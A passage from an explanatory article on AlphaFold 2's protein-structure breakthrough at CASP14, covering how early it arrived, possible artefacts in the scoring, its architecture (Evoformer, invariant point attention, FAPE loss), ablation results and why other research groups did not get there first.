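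AlQuraishi's expectations can serve as a substitute. He expected a median of 4 Å in 2022, and 1.6 Å only around the end of the decade. If that means 2030, he expected an improvement of 2.4 Å in eight years, or 0.3 Å a year. Extending that line back gives 4.6 Å for 2020, so AlphaFold 2's 1.6 Å came (4.6 − 1.6) / 0.3 = 10 years early. This is exactly AI Impacts' threshold, but "the end of the decade" is imprecise and the forecast is retrospective.

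No such calculation is possible for z-scores, which are not comparable between rounds.

Most of these differences come from whether "accuracy" means the overall fold or the atomic detail. Predictions of the overall fold were improving quickly before 2020, and by that standard AlphaFold 2 arrived only a little early. It was much earlier on atomic detail, which even well-informed competitors had expected to take most of the decade.

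### The rest of the field

The other groups improved at roughly their earlier pace. *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins*, by the forum user erek, quotes a news article with scores for the hardest class of targets. AlphaFold 1 scored 58 in 2018, about six points more than the next best team, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, about 26 points more than the next best. The runner-up's score therefore rose about nine points, from about 52 to about 61, which is close to the ten points per round estimated for 2012 to 2016. At 4.5 points a year, the other groups would have needed almost six more years to reach 87.

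The figures are second-hand, but they fit other evidence. AlQuraishi found that the runner-up's RMSD was about what he would have expected if the field were on course to reach 4 Å in 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that automatic servers in CASP14 did about as well as the best groups of any kind had done in CASP13. DeepMind did not enter a server, so other groups made this progress. However, the precision of contact predictions, one input to their methods, did not rise above its 2018 level, perhaps because most groups had turned to predicting distances.

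### Possible artefacts

The organisers found the CASP14 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds. Before seeing the full results, AlQuraishi had worried that easier targets might have raised AlphaFold 2's scores. The other groups worked on the same proteins and gained only about as much as usual, which also suggests that the targets were not easier. Few of AlphaFold 2's predictions fell far below its high median. By AlQuraishi's count, only five of the 93 scored below 70.

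A second suspicion was that the network had overfitted, in effect memorising known structures, and would fail on unfamiliar ones. CASP's blind design guards against this, and AlphaFold 2's scores fell only slightly on targets with no detectable relative of known structure. In a separate test early in the pandemic, the CASP community predicted the structures of ten SARS-CoV-2 proteins that nobody had yet solved. Experimenters later solved two of them, and the AlphaFold team's models were by far the most accurate, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The team made those models with an earlier version of the system that competed in CASP14.

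DeepMind competed among the groups that had three weeks and could adjust their predictions by hand, so human judgement might explain part of the result. Jumper and colleagues report that one researcher at a time, on a weekly rota, ran the system and checked its output, and that most predictions were submitted unchanged. Interventions on three targets noticeably affected the average. In each case, the team relied on AlphaFold 2's own estimate of its accuracy because they did not know the correct structures.

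The most elaborate of these concerned an RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues, which CASP released both whole and in nine pieces. For some pieces, a database search turned up few related sequences, whereas a search with the full chain turned up many more. But when AlphaFold 2 predicted the whole chain at once, parts of it came out unfolded, probably because the network had trained on much shorter stretches. The team found a way round this in four steps:

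1. It searched for related sequences with the full chain.
2. It cut the resulting alignment into pieces.
3. It predicted the pieces separately.
4. It gave several of these structures back to the network as artificial templates for the whole chain.

The average score on the nine pieces was 85.4, compared with 67.4 when the system worked on each piece from its own search.

Across all domains, the interventions raised the average score of the first-choice models by 1.14 points, from about 86.9 to 88.0. That gain is far smaller than the gap to the runner-up. When Jumper and colleagues re-ran every target with the automatic system as it stood at the end of the contest, the advantage of the hand-adjusted models shrank to 0.01 points. This comparison is less independent than the first, because the team had improved the system in response to problems it met on these same targets.

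Another possible explanation, heavy computation on each protein, appears unlikely. Jumper and colleagues report that a prediction took less than a day, and usually much less, although DeepMind's announcement had said that the system could determine structures "in a matter of days". The team normally made five predictions with five versions of the trained network and ranked them by estimated accuracy. Choosing the top one instead of an average one added only 0.7 points. The team made an exception for one difficult SARS-CoV-2 protein, generating more than 20 candidates with an experimental version of the network. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, an essay written five years after the method's publication, couteiral estimates that the released program could answer most structure questions in a few hours for a handful of dollars.

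### Errors in the measured structures

CASP scores a model by its agreement with experiment, so errors in the experiment lower the score of a correct model. Until 2020 the organisers could usually ignore this because the models were much less accurate than the measurements. AlphaFold 2's models were accurate enough that when one disagreed with the experiment, the organisers had to ask which was wrong.

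AlphaFold 2's lowest scores illustrate the problem. Of the five predictions below 70, two were for structures measured by NMR and three were for chains that belong to larger complexes. For one NMR target, T1029, AlphaFold 2's model matched the raw NMR data better than the experimenters' own structure did. A later reanalysis of the data produced a new structure, and AlphaFold 2's original model scored 89 against it. The reanalysis used the model, so the 89 is not a blind result, but the model's better match with the raw data does not depend on the new structure. The other NMR protein is flexible, and AlphaFold 2's model may show a shape that the protein adopts some of the time.

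Crystals cause subtler errors because neighbouring copies of a protein press against one another and can bend its loops. Daniel Rigden, who assessed the refinement category, examined seven targets whose best models disagreed with experiment in small regions. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 were close to a contact between neighbouring copies. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the model is probably closer to the protein's natural shape in those places than the crystal structure is.

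Some of the drop from 95 to 85 along the CASP14 trend line may also come from differences in measurement quality. Most of the hardest targets had cryo-EM, NMR or low-resolution X-ray data, whereas 90% of the easiest had good X-ray data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real loss of accuracy on hard proteins. Experimental error probably lowered AlphaFold 2's scores on balance, so it does not explain the jump.

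### Structures solved with the models

The best evidence from outside the scoring system comes from crystallography. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase (the position of the wave in its cycle), and researchers need both to calculate atomic positions. If they have a good model of the protein, they can use a computer to place it in the crystal and calculate approximate phases from it. This technique, called molecular replacement, fails if the model differs too much from the real structure.

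At an online meeting in August 2020, before anyone outside CASP's leadership had linked group 427 to DeepMind, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that the group had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated somehow. To rule out cheating, the assessors used the receptor on which Lupas and colleagues had been stuck for almost a decade. Nobody had its structure, so nobody could have leaked it. Lupas and colleagues solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's models, which scored around 80, so a model can evidently be valuable to experimenters at a score well below 90. The next best models scored around 55 and had a good overall shape, but too many local errors to be of much use.

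In all, researchers solved three difficult CASP14 crystal structures with the help of submitted models, and built an atomic structure of a fourth protein from a blurred cryo-EM map. After the contest, Randy Read and colleagues tested how many of the other crystal structures could have been solved this way, and found a good enough model for all but two of those they tested. One model also helped correct a mistake in an experimental structure, where the experimenters had matched part of the sequence to the wrong place. The correction depended on which of two prolines joined the chain in a bent form, which this amino acid does about one time in 15, and the model had the right one.

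### What "solved" covers

Descriptions of the result varied in strength. CASP's press release of November 2020 announced a solution, but credited AlphaFold 2 with determining the shape of "many" proteins. The organisers' 2021 overview describes the problem as solved for single, ordered proteins, and elsewhere calls AlphaFold 2 an almost complete solution. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025) is slightly more cautious, describing the single-chain problem as "nearly solved" since 2020.

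AlQuraishi states the claim most precisely. Given a list of related sequences, AlphaFold 2 could predict the most stable structure of an ordinary single protein chain to within 3 to 4 Å more than 90% of the time. "Ordinary" excludes proteins that need a metal or another helper molecule to take their shape, and those that fold only as part of a complex.

AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of single protein chains, but most proteins work in combination with others, and CASP14 brought little progress on predicting complexes. AlphaFold 2 received no information about a chain's partners, so it did badly where the partners determine the shape. It scored 50.5 on a protein from the flagellum, the rotating tail of a bacterium, in which dozens of copies interlock and each takes over part of its neighbour's fold. It put a long sheet at the wrong angle to the rest of the chain.

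Many proteins also have more than one shape. LmrP, a transporter that carries molecules across a cell membrane, alternates between opening inwards and outwards. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions for it were almost identical. The team obtained the other shape only by deleting most of the related sequences and supplying templates of the outward or inward type. The team's third-choice model matched the crystal, in which a bound molecule held the transporter open to the outside. Jumper and colleagues cite a later analysis, based on distances measured by spectroscopy, which suggests that the first choice correctly showed the inward-facing shape. Both models may therefore have been right, but AlphaFold 2 alone did not show that the protein has two shapes or when it takes each one.

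AlphaFold 2 depended less on related sequences than critics assumed. Among free modelling targets in CASP12 and CASP13, accuracy fell clearly when few related sequences were available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no such fall in CASP14. In DeepMind's tests on a much larger set of proteins, accuracy did decline below about 30 sequences, although some predictions from a single sequence were still highly accurate. The organisers therefore think the method works for single sequences if the goal is only the overall fold. That partly answers the objection that real proteins fold without information from related sequences, but it does not cover atomic accuracy, where AlphaFold 2 stood out.

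AlQuraishi defends the word "solved" by distinguishing scientific problems from engineering ones. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether accurate prediction was possible with existing data or how long it would take. Afterwards, unusual proteins and complexes still required a great deal of work, but experts knew what that work was. The argument depends partly on AlQuraishi's prediction that more work would solve the remaining cases, though AlQuraishi was less sure of this for proteins with several shapes. People who reserve "solved" for a method that handles every case can reject the word without disputing any CASP14 scores.

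The claim does not cover the process of folding, which *Protein folds vs protein folding* treats as a separate question. It is also unclear what physics the network has learned. In CASP14 it correctly predicted the shape of the parts of two proteins that hold zinc atoms, and of the part of a third that holds two haem groups, although the calculation included neither zinc nor haem. A simulation of the forces between atoms would have needed both. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the network generalises well beyond the structures it was trained on, but has not learned the forces in any sense that physicists would recognise.

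## What did AlphaFold 2 do differently?

AlphaFold 1's network predicted distances between residues, and a separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that takes related sequences as input and outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen. DeepMind trained the whole network together on the accuracy of the final structure, an approach called end-to-end training. No single component accounts for the gain of about 30 points of GDT_TS between the two systems. Removing one component usually lowered the score by a few points at most, and the team reached the final design in stages between 2018 and 2020.

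ORF8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein with 106 residues, is a useful example of how the method works. It was a CASP14 target with few known relatives, and the network needed almost its full depth to predict its structure.

### Collecting the input

Like other prediction programs, AlphaFold 2 begins by building an alignment and looking for templates. For ORF8, Jumper and colleagues found only 19 related sequences at first, and 24 after adding another database. For LmrP, the transporter with two shapes, they had 5,702. The searches aim to miss as few relatives as possible, so some sequences in an alignment are not true relatives, but the network was trained on alignments with the same kind of error.

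The network turns this input into two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues in the target, or 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells for ORF8. Each cell in either table contains a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), a guide to the method with working code, explains that a pair cell initially records which amino acids the two residues are and how far apart they lie along the chain, with all separations beyond 32 places treated alike. Templates, if there are any, add distances.

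AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input, instead of coupling statistics calculated from it, and learns which correlations matter. It also keeps using the alignment, whereas earlier programs discarded it after deriving a contact map, as the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024) points out.

### The Evoformer

The largest part of AlphaFold 2 is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that repeat the same steps with different learned weights. Each block updates the alignment table using the pair table, then updates the pair table from the alignment table.

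Many of these steps use attention. For every residue in a row of the alignment, the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. How well one residue's query matches another's key determines how much of the second residue's value goes into the update of the first:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √c + b_ij )

Here q_i is the query of residue i and k_j is the key of residue j. Their dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. Each vector has c entries, and dividing by the square root of c keeps the scores moderate. The bias b_ij is a single number computed from the pair table's cell for i and j. Softmax converts the scores for all j into positive weights that add up to 1. If three residues have equal scores, each gets a weight of one third, but if the pair table adds 2 to one of the scores, that residue's weight rises to 79%. The current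 evidence about which residues are close therefore affects how the network reads the sequences. A similar step, without the bias, runs down each column and compares the same position across the related proteins.

The information then goes back to the pair table through an operation called the outer product mean:

update to z_ij = L ( average over s of u_si ⊗ v_sj )

The cell for residues i and j is z_ij, and s runs over the sequences. The short vectors u_si and v_sj come from sequence s at positions i and j. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and L is a learned set of weighted sums. Suppose one entry of u is high for a bulky residue at position 12, and one entry of v is high for a small residue at position 87. Their average product will be high if the two residues tend to occur together, the kind of pattern coevolution leaves. Earlier networks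 performed such a step once, according to Jumper and colleagues, while the Evoformer repeats it in every block.

*AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021), a post on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, uses an example to show why repetition helps. The alignment suggests that residues A and B touch. If they do, the geometry makes it likely that C and D are also close. In the next block, the pair table raises the weight on C and D, so the network can detect a correlation between their columns that was too weak to detect before.

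### Triangles of residues

Distances within a real object have to be consistent with one another. If residues A and B are 5 Å apart and B and C are 4 Å apart, then A and C are between 1 and 9 Å apart. If a fourth residue, D, is 12 Å from A and 6 Å from C, then A and C must also be at least 6 Å apart, which narrows the range to 6 to 9 Å. A network that predicts each pair separately can easily output distances that no arrangement of atoms would satisfy.

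The Evoformer deals with this through the triangle update, which changes the cell for one pair of residues using the two other sides of every triangle that contains it. Without some normalisation steps, the formula is:

z_ij ← z_ij + g_ij ⊙ L ( Σ_k a_ik ⊙ b_jk )

The sum runs over every possible choice of a third residue, k. The vector a_ik comes from the pair table's cell for i and k, b_jk comes from the cell for j and k, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. (This b is a vector, unlike the bias in the attention formula.) L is again a learned set of weighted sums. The gate g_ij, computed from z_ij, is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that can let the update through or block it. The cell for i and k differs from the cell for k and i, so a mirrored update uses a_ki and b_kj. For ORF8, one update covers 106³, or about 1.2 million, combinations of three positions.

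The update only gives the cell for A and C access to the cells for A–B and B–C, and training determines what the network does with them. The formula doesn't include the triangle inequality itself. AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that DeepMind's general approach was to use geometry to decide which parts of the network exchange information. Many other researchers, including AlQuraishi's own group, had tried to impose geometric rules on their networks mathematically.

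Each block also applies attention to triangles. To update the cell for i and j, the network weighs all the cells that share residue i, and the cell on the third side of each triangle biases the weights. It then does the same for the cells that share j. DeepMind developed the triangle update as a replacement for this attention that needs less computation. Jumper and colleagues found that networks with only one of the two could produce highly accurate structures, but that networks with both were more accurate.

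### Placing the residues in space

The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It takes the pair table and the first row of the alignment table, which belongs to the target protein, and treats each residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms. A frame T_i = (R_i, t_i) describes where residue i is: t_i gives its position and the matrix R_i its orientation. The frame also converts a point x from the residue's own coordinates to those of the whole protein:

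T_i ∘ x = R_i x + t_i

All 106 residues of ORF8 start at the same point, facing the same way. The structure module then moves and turns them into place in eight rounds of updates, which share one set of weights. It does not keep neighbouring residues joined while it does this, and DeepMind calls the result a "residue gas".

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, explains why treating residues as separate pieces helps. AlphaFold 1 changed a protein's shape by turning the joints of the chain, and a chain of 300 residues behaves like a robot arm with 900 joints. Turning one joint swings everything beyond it, so the search needs many small steps. Separate residues can all move to better positions at once. A penalty late in training discourages broken bonds, and a short physical calculation repairs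 any that remain in the finished structure but does not raise the GDT score.

In each round, a form of attention called invariant point attention (IPA) determines how strongly each residue influences every other. Apart from constant factors, the score that goes into the softmax is:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √c + b_ij − (γ/2) Σ_p | T_i ∘ q_ip − T_j ∘ k_jp |²

The first two terms are the same as in the Evoformer's attention. For the last term, the network gives each residue a few points in space, numbered by p. The query points q_ip have fixed positions relative to residue i, and the key points k_jp have fixed positions relative to residue j. The frames T_i and T_j convert both sets to shared coordinates, and the bars denote the distance between each query point and its matching key point. The learned positive number γ sets how much distance counts.

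With a single point per residue and an invented γ of 0.1, points 3 Å apart lower the score by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and points 12 Å apart lower it by 0.05 × 144 = 7.2. If the other terms are equal, the nearer residue gets about 850 times the weight of the farther one. A query point can also lie away from its own residue, for example 8 Å in front of it, so that only a residue in that place would get a high weight. AlQuraishi speculates that the network could recognise the arrangement of an enzyme's active site in this way.

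"Invariant" means that all the scores stay the same when the whole protein turns or shifts, because both sets of points move together and the distances between them do not change. The network therefore does not have to relearn the same local arrangement for every orientation. After each attention step, the module computes a small rotation and shift for each residue. It also predicts the side-chain angles, which fix the positions of the remaining atoms.

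### Running the network again

AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back in as extra input and repeats the whole calculation three times, which DeepMind calls recycling. Recycling makes the network effectively deeper without making it larger, because every pass uses the same weights. Four passes through 48 blocks amount to 192 steps.

To see how the predicted structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each block while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This gave them an intermediate structure at all 192 steps. LmrP's two domains had the right fold within the first few blocks. ORF8's predicted arrangement changed several times and settled only near the end. The team hypothesized that the network needs the alignment to find a rough structure early on but hardly needs it for later refinement. That would explain why extra sequences bring only small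 gains once an alignment has more than about 100.

### Estimating its own errors

AlphaFold 2 predicts how accurate its own structure is at each residue, using a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The score is an estimate of the local distance difference test (lDDT), which checks whether a residue lies at the right distances from its neighbours without laying the predicted structure over the experimental one. UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* lists scores above 90 as high confidence and scores below 50 as low confidence. A low score does not always mean a bad prediction, since some stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

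Jumper and colleagues compared the predicted score (pLDDT) with the true score for 10,795 chains newer than the training data. On average, a pLDDT of 90 corresponded to a true score of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT is useful but can be well off for a given protein. It mattered a great deal for ORF8, for which the team had many candidate structures. The model they ranked first by pLDDT scored 11.8 GDT_TS points above the average of the five they submitted. However, Jumper and colleagues warn that trying too many changes in search of a higher pLDDT would make it less reliable.

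A residue can fit its neighbours well even if its whole domain is in the wrong place. A separate estimate, the predicted aligned error, covers this case. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected error in one residue's position if the predicted and actual structures were aligned on another residue. A high value between two domains means their relative placement is uncertain.

### The frame-aligned point error

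Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The main part of AlphaFold 2's loss is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE):

FAPE = (1 / 10 Å) × average over i and j of min ( 10 Å, | T_i⁻¹ ∘ x_j − T*_i⁻¹ ∘ x*_j | )

Here x_j is the predicted position of atom j and T_i is the predicted frame of residue i. Asterisks mark the measured versions. T_i⁻¹ reverses the frame's conversion, so T_i⁻¹ ∘ x_j is the position of atom j relative to residue i. For every pair of residue and atom, the formula compares this position with the same relative position in the measured structure and counts any error above 10 Å as 10 Å.

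FAPE penalises mistakes that GDT_TS ignores. If a residue's alpha carbon is in exactly the right place but the residue is rotated by 30 degrees, GDT_TS does not change. In that residue's frame, however, an atom 10 Å away at right angles to the axis of rotation is off by 5.2 Å. The loss therefore trains the network to get residue orientations right, including the directions in which side chains point. FAPE also rules out mirror images. A mirror image of a protein has all the correct distances, so a loss based only on distances cannot distinguish it from the real structure, but its atoms lie on the wrong side of each frame.

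Wu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *FAFE*, found that FAPE gives the network very little signal for correcting a rotation that is far off. Such errors are a problem for antibodies bound to their targets, so they proposed a different loss for those cases.

### Training data and side tasks

DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by 30 April 2018, two years before CASP14. At first, each training example was a random stretch of up to 256 residues, chosen so that large families of similar proteins did not dominate. After about 10 million examples, DeepMind finished the training with longer stretches.

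The network also learned side tasks at the same time. In one, DeepMind hid or changed some residues in the alignment and trained the network to restore the originals. Doing this well requires using information about which positions vary together, so the network learned coevolution without anyone specifying a formula for it. In another, the network predicted the distance between each pair of residues from the final pair table. Further losses covered pLDDT and the side chains.

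More training data came from AlphaFold 2 itself, through a procedure called self-distillation:

1. DeepMind trained a first version of the network on known structures.
2. That version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences whose structures were mostly unknown, using their full alignments.
3. The team kept the confident predictions.
4. It trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures.

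The new network received only part of each alignment, so it had to predict the same structure from less evidence and could not just copy the first version's answers. Jumper and colleagues report that this training improved accuracy considerably, although the network was already highly accurate when trained only on measured structures.

### Removing components one at a time

An ablation study removes or replaces a component, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy falls. Jumper and colleagues tested their ablated networks on 87 domains from CASP14 and on 2,261 recent protein chains without a good template. They charted the results but gave no table of values. The first three losses below are approximate figures that Jumper recalled five years later when talking to Machine Learning Street Talk. The last three are exact figures from the Nature paper for a related test, in which the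 team kept the trained networks but left out databases of metagenomic sequences, which come from DNA in samples such as soil and seawater.

| Change | Loss in GDT points |
|---|---|
| Remove IPA | 2 to 2.5 |
| Supply correlations between pairs of positions in place of the raw alignment | 1 to 2 |
| Remove both IPA and recycling | 12 to 15 |
| Leave out the BFD sequence database | 0.4 |
| Leave out the MGnify sequence database | 0.7 |
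| Leave out both databases | 6.1 |

Sources disagree about how much recycling matters. AlQuraishi reads the charts as showing that removing recycling hardly changes accuracy as long as IPA is kept. A reader of his post replied that lDDT drops a lot without recycling, and the paper describes recycling's contribution as marked. The two test sets were scored with different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

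Other components matter mainly for certain proteins. According to AlQuraishi, removing the task of restoring hidden residues substantially reduces accuracy when the alignment is thin, but not when there is only a single sequence. Removing IPA and recycling together also hurts proteins with thin alignments most, perhaps because the network has to rely on general knowledge of protein structure to fold them. Hayduk estimates that templates add a point or two for proteins with deep alignments and somewhat more for the rest.

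The losses are not additive. Removing the two databases one at a time lowers accuracy by 0.4 and 0.7 points, or 1.1 in total, but removing both lowers it by 6.1. Either database alone usually supplies enough sequences to stay above the threshold of about 30. When both are missing, a few proteins lose more than 20 points. IPA and recycling seem to overlap in the same way, since each can refine a rough structure. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that the team had solved most problems in two ways because this worked better than one. A small loss in an ablation may therefore mean that a component does little, or that another component can do the same job.

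### One idea or many?

The ablations contradict a popular explanation at the time, which credited AlphaFold 2's success to IPA and, more broadly, to equivariance. A network is equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Researchers had been developing such networks for several years, and many took AlphaFold 2 as proof of their value. By Jumper's figures, however, IPA accounted for at most 2.5 of the 30 points, or about 8%. AlQuraishi was shocked to find that without IPA, the network could output coordinates directly and do almost as well. He still does not consider IPA unimportant, because with recycling removed, eight light rounds of it nearly made up for three further passes through the Evoformer.

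The Evoformer is a stronger candidate, since Jumper attributes more than 90% of both the computation and the accuracy to it. But it combines several ideas: attention to the raw alignment, constant exchange with the pair table, and two kinds of triangle operation, either of which works fairly well without the other. Jumper also considers the use of frames and the FAPE loss more important than IPA, although he gives no figure for them.

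AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2 trained on the same structures, so more structures cannot explain the gain. AlQuraishi's laboratory later retrained the AlphaFold 2 design on about 1% of the known structures, and it was still more accurate than AlphaFold 1. Jumper concludes that the new ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data. That comparison counts only structures, and the retrained network still had access to large sequence databases, some newer than DeepMind's.

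The best evidence that the 30-point gain came from many ideas is that none of the ablated networks scored as low as AlphaFold 1. Even the worst of them, which had neither IPA nor recycling, lost only about half of the gain. Jumper compares the result to hitting "18 doubles" in baseball rather than one or two home runs, and AlQuraishi thinks the paper contains enough for six or seven good machine learning papers. Both had reasons to be impressed by the whole design, but their view fits the measurements. The ablations cannot show how much each idea added when the team first introduced it, because they start from a finished system whose parts had been adjusted to one another.

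### From 2018 to 2020 inside DeepMind

DeepMind has not published a record of its internal accuracy over these two years. The slides of Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), give the fullest account of the order of events, but they include few numbers, and he wrote them knowing how the work had turned out.

AlphaFold 1 was the best system of its day but "still far, far off" from the accuracy that experimenters needed, Jumper told the BBVA Foundation, a Spanish organisation that awards science prizes. The team next worked on prediction without any evolutionary data. The researchers wanted to learn how to build physics into a network, and the restriction also forced them to abandon their highly tuned existing systems. This work produced the first version of the structure module.

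In about October 2018, two months before CASP13 announced its results, the team fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into the new module. The combination scored around 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1. The researchers still took this as a strong sign that end-to-end prediction would work, because a network that produced a structure directly had come close to a carefully tuned system. The equivariant attention that later drew much notice dates from the same month. Jumper recalls that the team tried to improve it, saw no benefit for AlphaFold as a whole, and moved on.

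The clearest improvement came when the team restarted its work on evolutionary data. They trained networks to fill in missing parts of alignments, using attention that alternated between rows and columns. Jumper describes this as "almost immediately better" than the earlier work, and credits the improvement to the match between the network's operations and the scientific problem. The slides do not include the number of points gained. The team then connected the new network to the structure module and trained the two together.

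Progress after that came from a long series of experiments, most of which failed. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that a researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well. Some successes were surprising. Perhaps six months to a year into the project, the part of the network that handled residue pairs still mixed attention with convolutions like those in AlphaFold 1. Someone deleted the convolutions without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate. The team also developed the triangle operations, self-distillation and the confidence estimates after the restart.

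Most of the gain was probably in place before CASP14 began, judging by DeepMind's results in the coronavirus exercise of early 2020. AlphaFold's accuracy within DeepMind therefore seems to have risen in uneven steps, at least one of them large. Outsiders saw a single leap because, apart from that small exercise, CASP did not test AlphaFold between 2018 and CASP14 in 2020.

The team kept developing the network during the contest. To stop long chains such as the RNA polymerase from coming out partly unfolded, they trained it further on stretches of 384 residues instead of 256. According to Jumper and colleagues, this fixed the problem, and they used the improved network for many of the later targets. For CASP14 they also ran the network several times on different random samples of each alignment and combined the results, but they found after the contest that a single run was about as accurate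 and eight times faster.

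## Why had no other group got there first?

Most of AlphaFold 2's ingredients were public before CASP14. Researchers elsewhere had published work on attention, networks that handle rotation consistently and models trained end to end, and anyone could download the main structure and sequence databases. No other group turned these into an accurate system. Proposed explanations include DeepMind's staff, computers and skill in machine learning. Others are that academic research was small in scale and secretive, and that drug companies were absent from the field.

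David Baker's university laboratory came close to matching AlphaFold 2 in 2021 with a network called RoseTTAFold, described in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. This suggests that AlphaFold 2 was not too large or too expensive for a university to build. But copying is easier than inventing, because the copier knows that the goal is reachable and roughly how to reach it. Universities could therefore have had enough staff and computers to rebuild the design but too few to find it first.

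### What was public, and what it lacked

Attention began in machine translation in 2014, and the Transformer, a network built mainly from attention, followed in 2017, according to Bouatta and colleagues. Researchers then trained Transformers on protein sequences by hiding some residues and making the network restore them. These networks learned which positions vary together, but they did not output structures. Bouatta and colleagues cite a Transformer for whole alignments, but it dates from 2021, after CASP14. Jumper recalls that attention along both the rows and columns of an alignment brought the clearest improvement during AlphaFold 2's development. The most valuable idea may therefore have been one that nobody outside DeepMind had published in full, although AlQuraishi mentions simpler precedents in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*.

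Researchers began developing rotation-aware networks in 2016. Specialists call them SE(3)-equivariant, after the mathematical name for the rotations and shifts of three-dimensional space. Early versions handled only quarter turns in two dimensions. Three-dimensional versions appeared in 2018, but they needed a lot of computing power, and apart from AlphaFold 2 nobody had used them well on anything as large as a protein. AlQuraishi's group had been working on this approach for two years when DeepMind presented its own version, and he writes that the computing requirements had slowed the group down. The delay probably mattered less than it seemed at the time, because AlphaFold 2 gained little from IPA, its own form of the idea.

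Two end-to-end folding models were public by December 2018. AlQuraishi had built the recurrent geometric network (RGN), the first end-to-end predictor of protein structure according to the review *3 = 1 + 2* (2023). John Ingraham and colleagues had built NEMO. Both models used much less evolutionary information than a full alignment contains. RGN's input was a profile, a table of how often each amino acid occurs at each position across related proteins. A profile can show that the amino acid at position 12 is usually bulky and the one at position 87 usually small, but not whether the two change together, so it leaves out coevolution.

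| | RGN | NEMO | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary input | Profile | Single sequence or profile | Full alignment, plus templates if available |
| How it builds the structure | Extends the chain piece by piece from predicted angles | Simulates the chain's motion under a learned energy function | Moves separate residues into place |
| Steps of refinement | None | About 200 | Eight per pass, over four passes |

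RGN predicted the angles at which the chain turns. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (2021) gives two reasons for working with angles: a protein has far fewer angles than coordinates, and the angles stay the same when the whole protein rotates. RGN took milliseconds and always produced a connected chain, but it could not correct an early mistake. NEMO could correct its mistakes gradually. Its network generated an energy function for each protein, and a simulation then moved the chain towards low energy with some random motion. AlQuraishi suspects that NEMO followed the physics too closely, since AlphaFold 2 later got better results by repairing bad structures through steps that no real protein would follow.

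In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi attributes RGN's poor performance in CASP13 mainly to its lack of coevolution data, which had become more valuable as sequence databases grew. CASP's software also rejected all of RGN's raw predictions because they contained physically impossible angles, so he had to pass them through Rosetta, which changed their shapes. On one target, the model followed the right overall path but scored only 34 because its local details were poor. He also had no time to retrain the network, so he entered a version about two years out of date.

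A competitor could reasonably have concluded from these results that end-to-end prediction did not work. Jumper and colleagues note that no earlier model that output coordinates directly had matched traditional, hand-built methods. AlQuraishi also met resistance from colleagues who thought a program had to search through many candidate shapes. He later wondered whether he and Ingraham had made a strategic mistake by not using alignments. AlphaFold 2 combined the end-to-end approach with the evidence that the successful programs used.

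Data did not set DeepMind apart. The team states in CASP's *Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction Abstract Book* (2020) that it trained AlphaFold 2 on public data similar to AlphaFold 1's. The Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures, mostly from academic laboratories. The team also used one custom-made database, BFD, which had 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families, but it was public and several other CASP groups used it too.

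By 2020, other groups were also working on several of the ideas in AlphaFold 2. Judging by their titles in CASP's abstract book, one entry learned coevolution directly from the alignment, another tried to reduce contradictions between predicted distances, and two worked towards end-to-end prediction, one of them with a new version of RGN. These entries used separate methods, and sharing an aim with AlphaFold 2 does not mean that any of their designs would have worked as well. But they make it less likely that other groups were behind simply because they lacked ideas.

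### Computing

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of the TPU v3, a chip that Google designed for neural networks. Jumper and colleagues report that the first stage of training took about one week and the second took four more days. DeepMind described the hardware as roughly equal to 100 to 200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that academic groups usually use to train networks. Baker's and Zhang's groups told the CASP14 conference that they had used about four GPUs for a couple of weeks, according to a December 2020 Blopig post by a doctoral student who attended.

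| | AlphaFold 2, one training run | Baker's and Zhang's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Equivalent of 100–200 GPUs | About 4 GPUs |
| Duration | About 11 days | About 14 days |
| Total | 1,100–2,200 GPU-days | About 56 GPU-days |

One run of AlphaFold 2 thus took about 20 to 40 times as much computing. The gap was larger for the complete system, because DeepMind trained a preliminary network to generate extra training data and then trained five final networks. The student's estimate of roughly a hundredfold is reasonable for all six networks together.

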